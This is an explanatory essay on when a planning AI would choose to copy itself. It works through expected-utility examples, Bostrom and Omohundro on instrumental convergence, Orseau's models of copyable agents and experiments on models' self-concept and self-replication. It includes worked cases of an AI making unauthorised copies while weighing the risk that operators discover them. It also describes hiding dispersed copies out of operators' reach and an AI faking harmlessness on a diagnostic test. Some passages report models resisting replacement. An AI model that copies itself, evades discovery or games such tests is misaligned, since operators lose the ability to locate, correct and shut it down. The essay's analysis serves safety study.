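# Which goals lead a planning AI to copy itself

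## What it means for an AI to choose to copy itself

An AI system is software, so anyone with its files and a suitable machine can copy it. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the most important file holds the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. If someone loads that file onto a second machine with enough memory and starts the model there, two instances of it will be running. Companies do this routinely to serve their customers. It is more unusual for an AI to make the copy itself because it has worked out that another copy would serve its goal.

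The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, would try to break into other machines and copy itself. The practical concern is loss of control. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that developers cannot easily find or switch off copies running in places they do not know about. Whether a planning AI that can copy itself will do so depends on its goals. Some goals give it a reason to copy itself, others give it a reason not to, and for many the answer depends on circumstances.

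### How a planning AI chooses

A planning AI compares the predicted results of its options and picks one by how well they serve its goal. The usual model of such a system is the expected-utility maximiser. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an option can usually turn out in more than one way, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

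EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

It then takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose an AI has the job of cataloguing an archive. Its utility is 1 if the catalogue gets finished and 0 if it does not. It runs on a single server, which has a 20% chance of failing before the work is done, so working alone has an expected utility of 0.8. It could also start a copy on a second server with the same, independent chance of failure. Both servers would fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one instance would survive to finish the job with probability 0.96. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the operators discover the unauthorised copy and cancel the whole project. Copying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, so the AI copies itself. If the chance of discovery were 25%, the expected utility of copying would fall to 0.72, and the AI would work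 alone. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of discovery is about 17%.

The AI's goal stays the same throughout this example, and only its circumstances change its choice. A different goal can also change the choice. If the risk of discovery stays at 25%, but the AI gains an extra 0.2 of utility whenever it starts a second copy and the operators leave that copy in place, the expected utility of copying becomes 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.87, and the AI again chooses to copy itself.

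The model places no limit on what an agent may want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats it as an assumption about how agents pursue their goals, and concedes that it is a substantial one. Tarsney doubts some theorists' argument that enough optimisation pressure will turn any agent into an expected-utility maximiser. A language model on its own is not much of a planner, though it can behave like one inside a program that lets it make plans, act on them and revise them. The arithmetic above is best read as an idealisation that applies to a real system to the extent that the system weighs consequences.

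### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent values a terminal goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a terminal one. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example that people manufacture plastic because it is useful, whereas they want fun and delicious food for their own sake.

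In the first version of the archive example, copying is purely instrumental. The bonus of 0.2 adds a terminal reason. An agent whose terminal goal is that more copies of itself exist is a *terminal replicator*, and it may behave exactly like the archive AI while copying is useful for the catalogue. Their behavior can differ once the catalogue is finished, because in a well-functioning mind an instrumental goal lasts only while it is useful. The archive AI then has no reason to make more copies, and it may delete the spare one if the server costs money, but a terminal replicator still has a reason to keep copying itself.

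An AI can protect itself without valuing survival for its own sake. A robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to step out of the way of a truck. It only has to recognize that it can't deliver the coffee if it is destroyed. But if destroying itself were the surest way to deliver the coffee, it might do so more readily than a person would. An AI that values copies only as a means can be just as willing to sacrifice them for its goal.

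### What counts as a copy

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that "the same AI" might refer to a model (the weights), an instance (one running version of the model) or a thread (a single conversation or task). Whoever makes a copy has to decide whether to include the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole history of the task so far.

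Whether a copy shares an AI agent's goals depends on what is copied. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to several sources, including its training, its standing instructions, the user's request and the environment it works in. Suppose a user has asked an agent to plan a poetry reading. Copying only the agent's weights to another machine produces a capable system that doesn't have the goal of planning that reading. A useful copy for a planner is a second running instance of the same AI with the same goal system. Even then, if the goal refers to the agent holding it ("that *I* receive the reward"), an exact copy has a different goal from the original, because "I" now refers to the copy.

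A stored backup differs from a running copy because weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced, in tests that left them no other recourse. Such a backup might satisfy an AI that only wants to avoid being permanently lost. It wouldn't help an AI that has to finish a catalogue by Friday, unless someone started it up in time. Arbel and colleagues observe that a promise of preservation can make an AI accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares the AI's goals.

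An AI might also produce a modified successor, a later version with different weights and perhaps different abilities or goals. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a small language model taught a "child" model from its own output. The child learned the short program for reproducing itself almost perfectly, but only part of its parent's knowledge. For the archive AI, a more capable successor that still has the goal of finishing the catalogue is better than a plain copy, while one without that goal would take up a server and not help. A terminal replicator faces the harder question of how much a successor can differ and still count as itself. There is no agreed answer, even for an AI that changes gradually as its developers update its weights and instructions.

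Finally, an AI can build or hire different systems, called proxy agents, to promote its goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, mentions them alongside copies as protection against the loss of any one system. If the goal is to compute digits of pi, a thousand simple calculating programs will probably do more good than a thousand copies of a general-purpose AI. In practice, it is easy to mistake proxies for copies. In some of the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Claude and GPT models set up working installations of Alibaba's Qwen model instead of their own weights, so the AI that spread was different from the AI doing the work.

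### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals (his term for terminal goals) can vary independently, so that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system has no room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are easy to build. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can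 exist. Bostrom uses reproduction as one of his examples. It would be unsurprising for an intelligent alien to have motives related to reproduction, because evolution would have shaped it, but an artificial mind need not care about reproduction at all. A highly intelligent system could therefore be a terminal replicator or place no value on copies.

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which makes their behavior somewhat predictable. He discusses five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Copying oneself is not on the list, but he gives self-reproducing space probes as an example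 of a way to gather resources while using few. He also remarks that software able to duplicate itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one instance, provided its goal carries on. The thesis does not cover every goal and situation. Bostrom notes that an agent that needs many resources to expand may not find it worthwhile, and that one arriving after its rivals have taken everything may have nowhere to expand.

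Critics have focused on the step from saying that something would help an agent to saying that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same argument about self-preservation, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. The argument also applies to copying. If the archive AI with its 10% risk of discovery also has a mild dislike of acting without permission, worth a tenth of a finished catalogue, the value of copying drops from 0.864 to 0.764. This is below the 0.8 for not copying,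 so the AI does not copy itself to the second server.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to make it precise. He calls a goal convergent if most final goals make it rational to pursue, so that an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it. He finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent in this sense. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, though the thesis should predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Gallow is more doubtful. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that random desires make an agent favor some choices but don't guarantee that it will make them, and that we should not think it more likely than not that such an agent will act to promote its own survival.

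If that is right, an argument for copying that starts from a general drive to survive has a weak first step, and starting from the AI's goal is more promising. *The Veto Variable* does this for shutdown. It argues that if a goal requires the AI to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown logically reduces success, whatever is true of agents in general. We can analyze copying the same way. Instrumental convergence gives, at most, a reason to suspect that an AI with unknown goals might want copies. Once we know the goal and the circumstances, we can work out whether copying would help achieve it.

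### Ability, choice and numbers

Discussions of self-copying AI often conflate three questions: whether an AI can copy itself, whether doing so would serve its goal, and whether AIs that copy themselves come to outnumber those that do not. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Most experiments so far have tested whether models can copy themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic published a test on a simulated network of eight machines, which Nolan describes. The researchers planted a program on one machine with the task of spreading to the rest and setting up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, was the only openly available model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence, though Anthropic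 expected a small model to catch up by the end of the year. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. The missing login affects how hard the task was, but the instruction matters more to the question of choice, because it gave the programs the goal of spreading. The models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* were also prompted to replicate. Neither experiment is evidence about whether a model with some other goal would choose to copy itself.

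A type of AI can become common without any AI having chosen to copy itself. A popular model may end up on a million machines because people chose to download it. Hintze built even simpler replicators, tiny language models that respond to a fixed prompt by writing out a program, which then trains another model to write out the same program. These models don't compare options, but in each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and the errors in the others were all fatal. When Hintze added some inert text to the program, a harmless error appeared in it, and all 40 descendants he checked had inherited the error.

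Selection is a change in a population that happens because some types leave more copies than others and pass on their differences, whether or not anyone intends it. Hintze stresses that copying alone is not enough for evolution, which also needs heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. An AI that copies its weight file exactly produces no variation, so a family of such copies does not evolve, however large it grows. Selection can still change a mixed population. If two different AIs both copy themselves exactly and one does it twice as often, that one will soon make up most of the total.

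Choice and selection can also favor the same behavior, which makes them easy to confuse. Arbel and colleagues imagine companies run by AI managers. The managers choose to guard the company's money and computing power because they foresee what carelessness would lose them. Selection favors the same caution, because companies with careless managers run out of both resources and disappear, whatever the managers were thinking. An observer who sees only the well-run survivors cannot tell how much choice and selection each contributed.

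Selection can make goals that lead to copying more common, even if no AI ever changes its goals. This happens when AIs have different goals, those differences affect how much they copy themselves, and the copies inherit the goals. A planning AI may also anticipate this. If the archive AI expects faster-copying rivals to occupy every spare server by next month, it may have a reason to copy itself now that it would not have had without rivals.

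## Goals that value copies for their own sake

A terminal replicator prefers a world with more running copies of itself to a world with fewer, even when the extra copies do nothing else that it cares about. Its simplest utility function is U = N, where N is the number of copies running, but this doesn't specify when to count them. An agent that counts the copies running on one date can spend the time before then building computers, while an agent that adds up the days each copy runs loses some utility by waiting to copy itself. An agent may also value copies alongside other things. The archive AI, for example, gained 0.2 from a second copy and 1 from a finished catalogue.

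People who loosely say that an AI "wants to replicate" could mean any of four goals. The AI could value the number of running copies, or only the survival of at least one. It could value the spread of its goals, whatever systems hold them. Or it could value its own continued experience or reward, and make copies because it believes it will live on in them. Strictly, only an agent that values the number of copies is a terminal replicator, but the others sometimes behave like one.

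Suppose an AI can have a thousand identical copies of itself, one more capable successor with the same goals, or a tool that does the AI's current job better than a copy would but has no goals and cannot reproduce.

| What the AI values | A thousand identical copies | One better successor | A sterile tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of running copies | Wants all of them | Counts it as one copy at most, unless it will go on to make many more | Worthless, unless it helps to make copies |
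| The survival of at least one copy | Wants the first few | Useful if it counts as the same agent | Useful only as protection |
| The spread of its goals in any system | A thousand more systems with its goals | One more system with its goals | Worthless in itself |
| Its own experience or reward | Worthless in themselves, unless it regards the copies' rewards as its own | The same | Wants it if it brings more reward |
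| Something else, such as a finished catalogue | Wants as many as help | Prefers it to a plain copy | Prefers it to a copy |

An AI whose utility equals its number of copies (U = N) values the thousandth copy as much as the first, while an AI that values survival soon gains little from extra copies. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of failing, like the archive AI's servers, a third copy raises the chance that at least one survives only from 0.96 to 0.992. With ten copies, the chance of losing them all is about one in ten million, so another 990 would add almost nothing.

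Wanting more systems to share a goal is also different from wanting the goal achieved. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would choose a world full of paperclips where nothing shares its goal over a world with a million paperclip maximisers and no wire to make paperclips from.

### The sterile-tool test

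The last column of the table suggests a way to tell a terminal replicator from an AI that copies itself only as a means. If we ignore the risk of discovery, the archive AI's catalogue gets finished with probability 0.96 when there is a copy on the second server. If the AI could instead install a cataloguing program there that fails only 10% of the time, the chance that both servers fail would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the catalogue would get finished with probability 0.98. An AI that cares only about the catalogue would therefore install the program.

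An AI that also values the copy for its own sake may choose it over the program. If starting a copy is worth an extra *b* to the AI, it chooses the copy whenever 0.96 + *b* is more than 0.98, so *b* must be more than 0.02. An experimenter could gradually make the program more reliable and record when the AI switches to it. An AI that still chooses the copy over a program that never fails must value the copy for its own sake at more than 0.04 of a finished catalogue.

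The test works only if the AI believes that the tool is better. Otherwise it might choose the copy out of caution, because a copy can deal with surprises as the AI would and a narrow program cannot. The choice must also be the AI's last chance to make copies. A terminal replicator would accept a chip factory, even though the factory makes no copies of the AI, if it could use the chips to run more copies later. A terminal replicator that recognised the test might also choose the tool to look harmless. Choosing the tool is therefore weak evidence that an AI places no value on copies, particularly if the AI would gain from appearing not to value them.

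### Indexical goals

A paperclip maximiser and its exact copy want the same outcome, so either would give up its server to the other if that meant more paperclips. Two copies that each want reward for themselves want different outcomes, even though their code is identical. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, and where and when. A goal that refers to the agent holding it is indexical in the same sense.

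Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, explain the difference by where the information that determines an agent's reward comes from. They call the largest set containing all of that information the agent's "locus of self". Clones that calculate their rewards from the same shared facts about the world always get matching rewards, while clones whose rewards depend only on information private to their own bodies are self-interested. In their example, clones arise by accident when an AI moves itself across a network and the original isn't deleted, or when an AI spread over several machines loses the connection between them. If getting more reward requires more of a scarce resource, two self-interested clones will each want that resource for themselves, and neither can count on controlling the other. The proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't rule out an AI whose locus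 of self expands to include new clones. Such an AI would stay aligned with its clones, but it would have to tell real ones from intruders.

How a designer makes an AI selfish also affects its copies' goals. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists several designs. In one, the AI's utility depends on what it perceives, so a copy will value its own perceptions and not the original's. In another, the AI has a fixed goal about the world that includes a detailed description of the AI itself. If the description fits only the original ("the instance on server 12"), an exact copy will work for the original's benefit. If it fits anything running the same code, each instance will work for the benefit of both. Neither version of this fixed goal is indexical. The original's behavior might look equally selfish in all three cases until someone copies it.

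A self-interested agent might reasonably care about its copy's reward as much as its own. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought identity was the wrong thing to care about. According to Moore and Gottlieb's summary of his Branch Line case in *Never forget where you came from*, a future copy of me might not be me, but I could still have as much reason for special concern about it as about my own future. An AI that took this view could make copies because it valued its own future.

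### Which future belongs to the agent

*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) works out what such an agent would do. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which has unlimited computing power and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI has one body and one stream of observations, so it is always clear which future rewards are its own.

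In Orseau's framework, agents occupy numbered slots, which we can think of as computers or robot bodies. At each step, every agent acts. The environment then copies some agents into other slots, deletes others, and sends each remaining agent an observation, which includes a reward. The agents do not know which slot they are in and cannot see what the others do. To get definite results, Orseau mostly studies environments in which agents cannot affect each other, which rules out fights between copies.

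If the environment can copy an agent, "maximise your future reward" can mean different goals, depending on whose rewards count. In Orseau's list of options, the agent could count the rewards in slot 1, the rewards in the slot it occupies now, or the rewards of its first copy. It could also count the rewards of all its copies, of every agent with exactly the same history, or of every agent descended from a common ancestor. Orseau even includes a rule under which the agent switches from counting the rewards in one prime-numbered slot to counting those in the next, to show how little the mathematics restricts the choice.

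Two of these ideas receive most of the attention. A *slot-centred* agent cares about what happens in one particular slot, much as someone might want to increase the balance of one bank account and ignore the others. A *copy-centred* agent cares about all its copies and gives equal weight to each one made at the next step. Orseau says this could mean either that the agent cares about every copy or that it expects to become one of them and does not know which.

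The copy-centred agent averages its copies' rewards instead of adding them up. Orseau chose averaging because the sum can become infinite, which would leave the agent unable to compare its options. Later rewards count for less, since each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ (gamma). But if γ is 0.9 and the number of copies doubles at every step, the combined weight of the copies' rewards grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Averaging avoids this problem but also removes most of the value of copying. If each of a thousand copies would receive the same reward as the original, an agent that adds up the rewards values that outcome a thousand times as much as having no copies, while one that averages them is indifferent.

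Orseau's companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), applies these definitions to two kinds of teleportation. In the first, cut and paste, only one copy of the agent exists at any time. At each step the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or move to a new slot for a reward of R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′. The slot-centred agent never moves if R′ is positive, however large R is, because it values nothing that happens in another slot.

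The second kind leaves the original in place for a while. If the agent agrees, the environment puts a copy in a new slot and gives that copy R. The original receives nothing, and the environment deletes it one step later. The slot-centred agent again refuses. For the copy-centred agent, we can compare the value V of always staying with that of always agreeing:

Always stay: V = R′ + γV, so V = R′ / (1 − γ)

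Always agree: V = ½(R + γV) + ½ × 0, so V = R / (2 − γ)

The halves are there because the doomed original has as much weight as the new copy. The agent agrees only if

R > R′ × (2 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The reward for teleporting has to be more than 11 times the reward for staying when γ is 0.9, and more than 101 times when γ is 0.99. An original that exists for one extra step and only misses a reward is enough to deter the agent. If the agent added up its copies' rewards, the doomed original would contribute zero, the value of always agreeing would be R / (1 − γ), and the agent would agree whenever R was greater than R′.

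An agent that adds rewards across copies has a reason to make any copy that will receive a positive reward, so it behaves much like a terminal replicator. An agent that averages them has a reason to make a copy only if the copy will do better than the agent itself would.

Ordinary AIXI, which has no concept of slots, also learns to agree whenever R is greater than R′. Orseau traces this to a kind of survivorship effect. AIXI learns only from its own history, which contains no deletions. Orseau's slides include a human version, in which someone duplicates you each night in your sleep. One of you wakes in a blue room with $100,000, and the other wakes in a red room and dies painlessly. After a thousand nights of an unpaid version, you have woken in the blue room every time. So has everyone else who is still alive, because the people who woke in the red room are dead.

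Orseau proved that if the two rewards are equal, a slot-centred agent that has to learn about its environment will stick to a policy once someone has forced it to follow that policy for long enough. The policy could be always to teleport or never to. The agent assumes that it has been in the right slot all along, so any change of habit might take it out of that slot.

### Goal continuity as survival

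For an AI with a goal outside itself, most of these puzzles do not arise. Bostrom argues that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, because a future agent with the same goals will keep pursuing them whatever body it has. Survival seems more fundamental for people, but he attributes this to survival usually being one of our final goals. He imagines advanced software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities. It might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and keeping the same goal would be a large part of what survival meant for them.

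This instrumental argument has exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its final goals so that it truly values keeping its promises, in order to win the trust of trading partners. It might also discard a part of its utility function that is probably not worth the storage it takes up. An AI that wants paperclips could accept either change if it expected more paperclips. An AI that valued the spread of its exact goals for their own sake would count the same change as a loss and weigh it against any gains.

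Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, puts survival on a sliding scale. An AI has a pattern, made up of things like its memories, traits and relationships, and other beings carry parts of that pattern to different degrees. In evaluating an outcome, the AI should multiply each being's wellbeing, *w*, by its connectedness to the AI's pattern, *c*, and add up the results:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Hendrycks prefers a measure of connectedness that discounts redundancy. It draws on Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing credit among people who contribute to a shared result. In the simplest version, the pattern consists of independent pieces of information, and the credit for each piece is split equally among everyone who has it. An AI that carries its pattern alone has a connectedness of 1. A thousand identical copies have a connectedness of 0.001 each, so if they are all equally well off, together they are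 worth as much as one.

If an AI values its memories and character, it loses almost nothing when 999 of its thousand identical copies are deleted. Hendrycks compares this to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, since the play is lost only if the last copy is shredded too. A spare copy is still useful as insurance, as it is for an AI that only wants at least one copy to survive. Copies also become harder to replace as they have different experiences. Deleting a copy after a minute loses very little, but after a year of separate work it may have memories that exist nowhere else, and it may have its own reasons to resist deletion. For the same reason, such an AI would welcome an upgrade that kept its memories and character, and resist one that erased them.

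The conclusion about copies depends entirely on the discount, and Hendrycks concedes that Eigenism does not require one. If connectedness were simply the amount of information two systems shared, each copy would have a connectedness of 1, a thousand happy copies would be worth a thousand times as much as one, and the AI would have a reason to make as many as it could. Hendrycks also predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about connected wellbeing, partly because a system that works competently over long periods needs coherent priorities and some reason to continue. That inference seems hasty, because a paperclip maximiser also has coherent priorities, and it has a reason to continue as long as it can make more paperclips.

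### What language models take themselves to be

Most of this theory assumes that someone has specified what the agent's "I" refers to, but developers usually leave that open for language models. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) maps the possible identities of AI systems, and Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, cite it for one of the candidates, the model's whole lineage. They tested five identities: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal and the preferences. For each one, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to and when it ends, and filtered out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They trained five openly available models on each set, producing 25 variants.

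Hao and Ho offered to copy a model's entire deployment to a place that already had all the systems it needed, so the copy would do no useful work. The original models approved 15% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved between 42% and 53% of the time. Those trained to identify with a single running instance, which by definition cannot exist twice, approved 24% of the time.

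Hao and Ho conclude that a tendency to self-propagate can emerge without any goal about replication. Their results support a weaker version of this, because the same training also made models more willing to copy an unrelated system, which the original models never approved. The original models favored copying themselves over copying the unrelated system by 15 percentage points, and models that identified with something copiable did so by 20 to 27 points. The training therefore added only 5 to 12 points of preference for copying themselves in particular, and the rest of the increase was a greater tolerance of copying in general.

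The models' answers about being replaced look more like concern for survival than a desire for more copies. When Hao and Ho proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical deployment, the models that identified with something that could be copied agreed 74% to 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. When the replacement was unrelated, they agreed only 13% to 52% of the time, compared with 58% for the original models. A model that wanted as many copies as possible would object to losing one in either case, but these models mostly objected when nothing they identified with was certain to remain.

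All of these were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the models had no tools or access to their own weights, so the results are evidence about what models will approve, not what they would do. Hao and Ho also trained each variant only once.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. The original models had it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. Another question had the models choose between a successor that kept what they identified with, such as their goal, and one that had a different goal and learned to identify with that. Only 2% or 3% chose the second, which would pass on their way of thinking about the self but not what they identified with. The original models answered much the same way when the question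 was about their preferences, so the training did not create this pattern.

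## When copying is a good means to another goal

An AI that does not value copies in themselves may still make them because they help it get something else. Omohundro has argued this since 2007, usually with the example of a chess-playing robot. His early reason was that copying offers protection. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists replication among the results of self-preservation. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he predicted that an AI would protect its utility function by replicating it and locking the copies in safe places. Such copies are stored as backups and do not run.

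*Minds Making Minds* (2011), slides for a talk in Australia, gives a reason for an AI to make running copies of itself. In its example, a chess robot's utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats, and several copies can play more chess than one.

### From the chess robot to copies

In 2013, Omohundro combined the two reasons in the example of a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot will win no more games if someone unplugs or destroys it. Running copies is one way to guard against this, because losing any one of them matters less. Damage usually happens in one place, as when a fire burns down a building, so copies protect the robot better if they are far apart. Several copies may also win more games together than one alone.

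Omohundro offers proxy agents as an alternative to copies at each step of his argument that concerns protection, so the argument gives the robot a reason to want other systems working towards its goal, but not necessarily copies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he imagines giving an AI a revulsion against changing its own code, and suggests that it might build proxy agents to run the changed code instead. An AI with an aversion to copying itself could similarly build proxy agents instead of copies.

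Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can play more chess by copying yourself, you should try to copy yourself. This is hard to dispute for an agent that has no other goals, but it is less clear how often copying would help.

Copying helps only if the goal reaches far enough into the future. A robot that cares only about winning its current game has little use for a copy that will take an hour to set up. For copies to be useful as extra players, the robot must also prefer winning many games to winning a few. Copies can be useful as protection even without that preference, since a robot that wants to win a single tournament next year still benefits from a higher chance of winning it.

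The copies must also have the same goal as the original, and that goal must count what they achieve. In a January 2012 article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro says only that the chess robot *may* want to replicate itself, depending on how its designers encoded its values. If its utility counts only games that the original wins, a copy's victories add nothing, though the copy might still be a useful sparring partner. If every copy's victories count, each new copy can add to the total. The utility function in the 2011 slides would then have a loophole, because two copies could play each other forever and score every time one of them won. If the robot's utility counts good chess no matter who plays it, the robot might do better to write a free chess program for a billion phones.

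Copies protect a goal only if they are unlikely to all fail together, and they must require few resources compared with other ways of getting the same benefit. The AI must also be able to copy itself, which a program that can only output chess moves cannot do.

Omohundro calls replication a drive, meaning a tendency that an agent acts on unless something in its goals contradicts it. The abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) goes further and lists replication among the "universal drives" of rational systems. Replication depends on so many conditions that the word "may" in the 2012 article seems closer to the truth.

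### How many backups are worth having

Suppose that each instance of an AI has a 60% chance of surviving long enough to finish a job, and that one survivor is enough. If the instances fail independently, *n* of them will all fail with probability 0.4ⁿ, so the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 − 0.4ⁿ

Finishing the job is worth 1, minus 0.05 for each extra copy. The last two columns of the table add a 50% chance that a single event destroys all the instances.

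| Instances | Chance of success | After the cost of copies | Chance of success with the shared danger | After the cost of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.790 | 0.420 | 0.370 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.836 | 0.468 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.487 | 0.337 |

Without the shared danger, a second instance raises the chance of success by 0.24 and a third by 0.096. A fourth would add only 0.038, less than its cost, so the planner stops at three. The shared danger halves these gains. A third instance would then add 0.048, just under its cost, so the planner stops at two.

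Backups are most valuable to an AI whose survival is uncertain. If each instance survives independently with probability *p*, a second instance raises the chance of success by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. If the first copy must raise that chance by more than 0.05 to be worth making, it is worth making only when *p* is between about 5% and 95%. Above that range, the original will almost certainly survive without a copy, and below it, the copy would almost certainly fail too.

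The shared danger also limits what any number of copies can achieve. If one event destroys every copy half the time, even a million copies succeed no more than half the time. Spreading copies out can help far more than adding them. If the AI puts two instances in such different places that one event destroys both only 10% of the time, they succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756. This is why Omohundro stresses dispersal. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives an extreme example, in which a superintelligent AI hides a copy in a solar-powered trailer in the desert. That copy would keep running even if people shut down the internet and every computer they knew about.

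Keeping copies far apart does not protect against flaws they share. If a malformed file crashes one instance of the archive AI, the same file will probably crash an exact copy on another continent. If the AI has misunderstood the archive's numbering system, all its copies will make the same mistake. A proxy with a different design may not share these weaknesses, so it can be the better backup even if it is less capable. On the other hand, *Instrumental Convergence* predicts that a superintelligence will prefer plans in which other agents make few important decisions, and an exact copy will at least tend to decide as the original would.

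The AI might also protect itself without making another agent. Omohundro's list of protective measures includes physical hardening, redundant data storage and better computer security. Suppose the AI in the table could make its own server 95% reliable by giving up 0.1 utility, the same amount it would give up to make two copies. Without the shared danger, its expected utility would then be 0.85, slightly better than the 0.836 it gets from three instances. Adding an ordinary copy as well would raise the chance of success by only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, less than the 0.05 utility it would give up for the copy, so the AI would fortify its server and make no copies.

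### Copies as extra workers

A copy can also help the AI get more done, most clearly when the copy comes with its own hardware. On hardware the AI already controls, a copy takes up memory and processing time that the AI could use in other ways.

Suppose the archive AI writes 100 catalogue entries a day on one server and then gets a second. It could spread a single instance over both servers to think faster, but some steps would take as long as before, so it would write 150 entries a day. Or it could start a copy on the second server. Each instance would then write 95 entries a day, because it would spend some time making sure that the two weren't cataloguing the same boxes. Copying is the better choice here, since the two instances would write 190 entries a day together.

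If the job is instead to piece together one badly damaged ledger, where each step depends on the one before, a copy would spend most of its time waiting for the original, so a single faster instance would finish sooner. Similarly, a chess robot in a single match needs more computing power for each move, while one that wants to win as many games as possible can use copies to play on many boards at once.

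Omohundro has a general rule for such decisions, the *resource balance principle*, which he explained in a 2007 talk with the example of designing a human body. If a little space would do the body more good in the heart than in the lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space. The design is best when a little extra space would do equal good in either organ. He applies the same principle to computer memory, algorithms and the subgroups of a group.

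We can treat copies as one more use for a limited resource. For example, the archive AI might have four spare servers, each of which can run either a copy or a program that reads old handwriting. The copies compete for the same boxes, so each adds less than the one before. The first adds 90 entries a day, the second 70, the third 50 and the fourth 30. The first handwriting program adds 80, the second 40 and the third 20. The best plan is three copies and one handwriting program, which together add 290 entries a day, while four copies would add only 240. If the first handwriting program added just 25, the AI would use all four servers for copies. If each copy added only 10, the AI would run at least three handwriting programs before making any copies.

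An AI that takes over other people's machines can still choose between running copies of itself on them and using them in other ways. In the 2012 article, the chess robot breaks into computers to run programs that help it play. The article describes a separate possibility in which the robot copies itself so that the copies can play. A robot with a thousand stolen computers could run a copy on each one, or use them all to search for better moves in a single game.

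### Probes that build more probes

In the backup example, the AI stops making copies because it has to pay for each one. If copies cost nothing, it would have no reason to stop, since every extra copy would raise the chance of success a little. Bostrom's example of self-reproducing space probes comes close to this.

A *von Neumann probe*, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that can repair itself and build more spacecraft like itself from materials it finds. Whoever launches the first successful probe pays only for that one, because its descendants get their matter and energy from the places they reach. If every probe built one more each time, there would be more than a hundred billion probes after 37 doublings. The doubling could not go on for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach can grow only with the cube of the time since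 launch, which is eventually much slower than repeated doubling. Even so, Bostrom thinks the probes could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, if nobody else already lives there.

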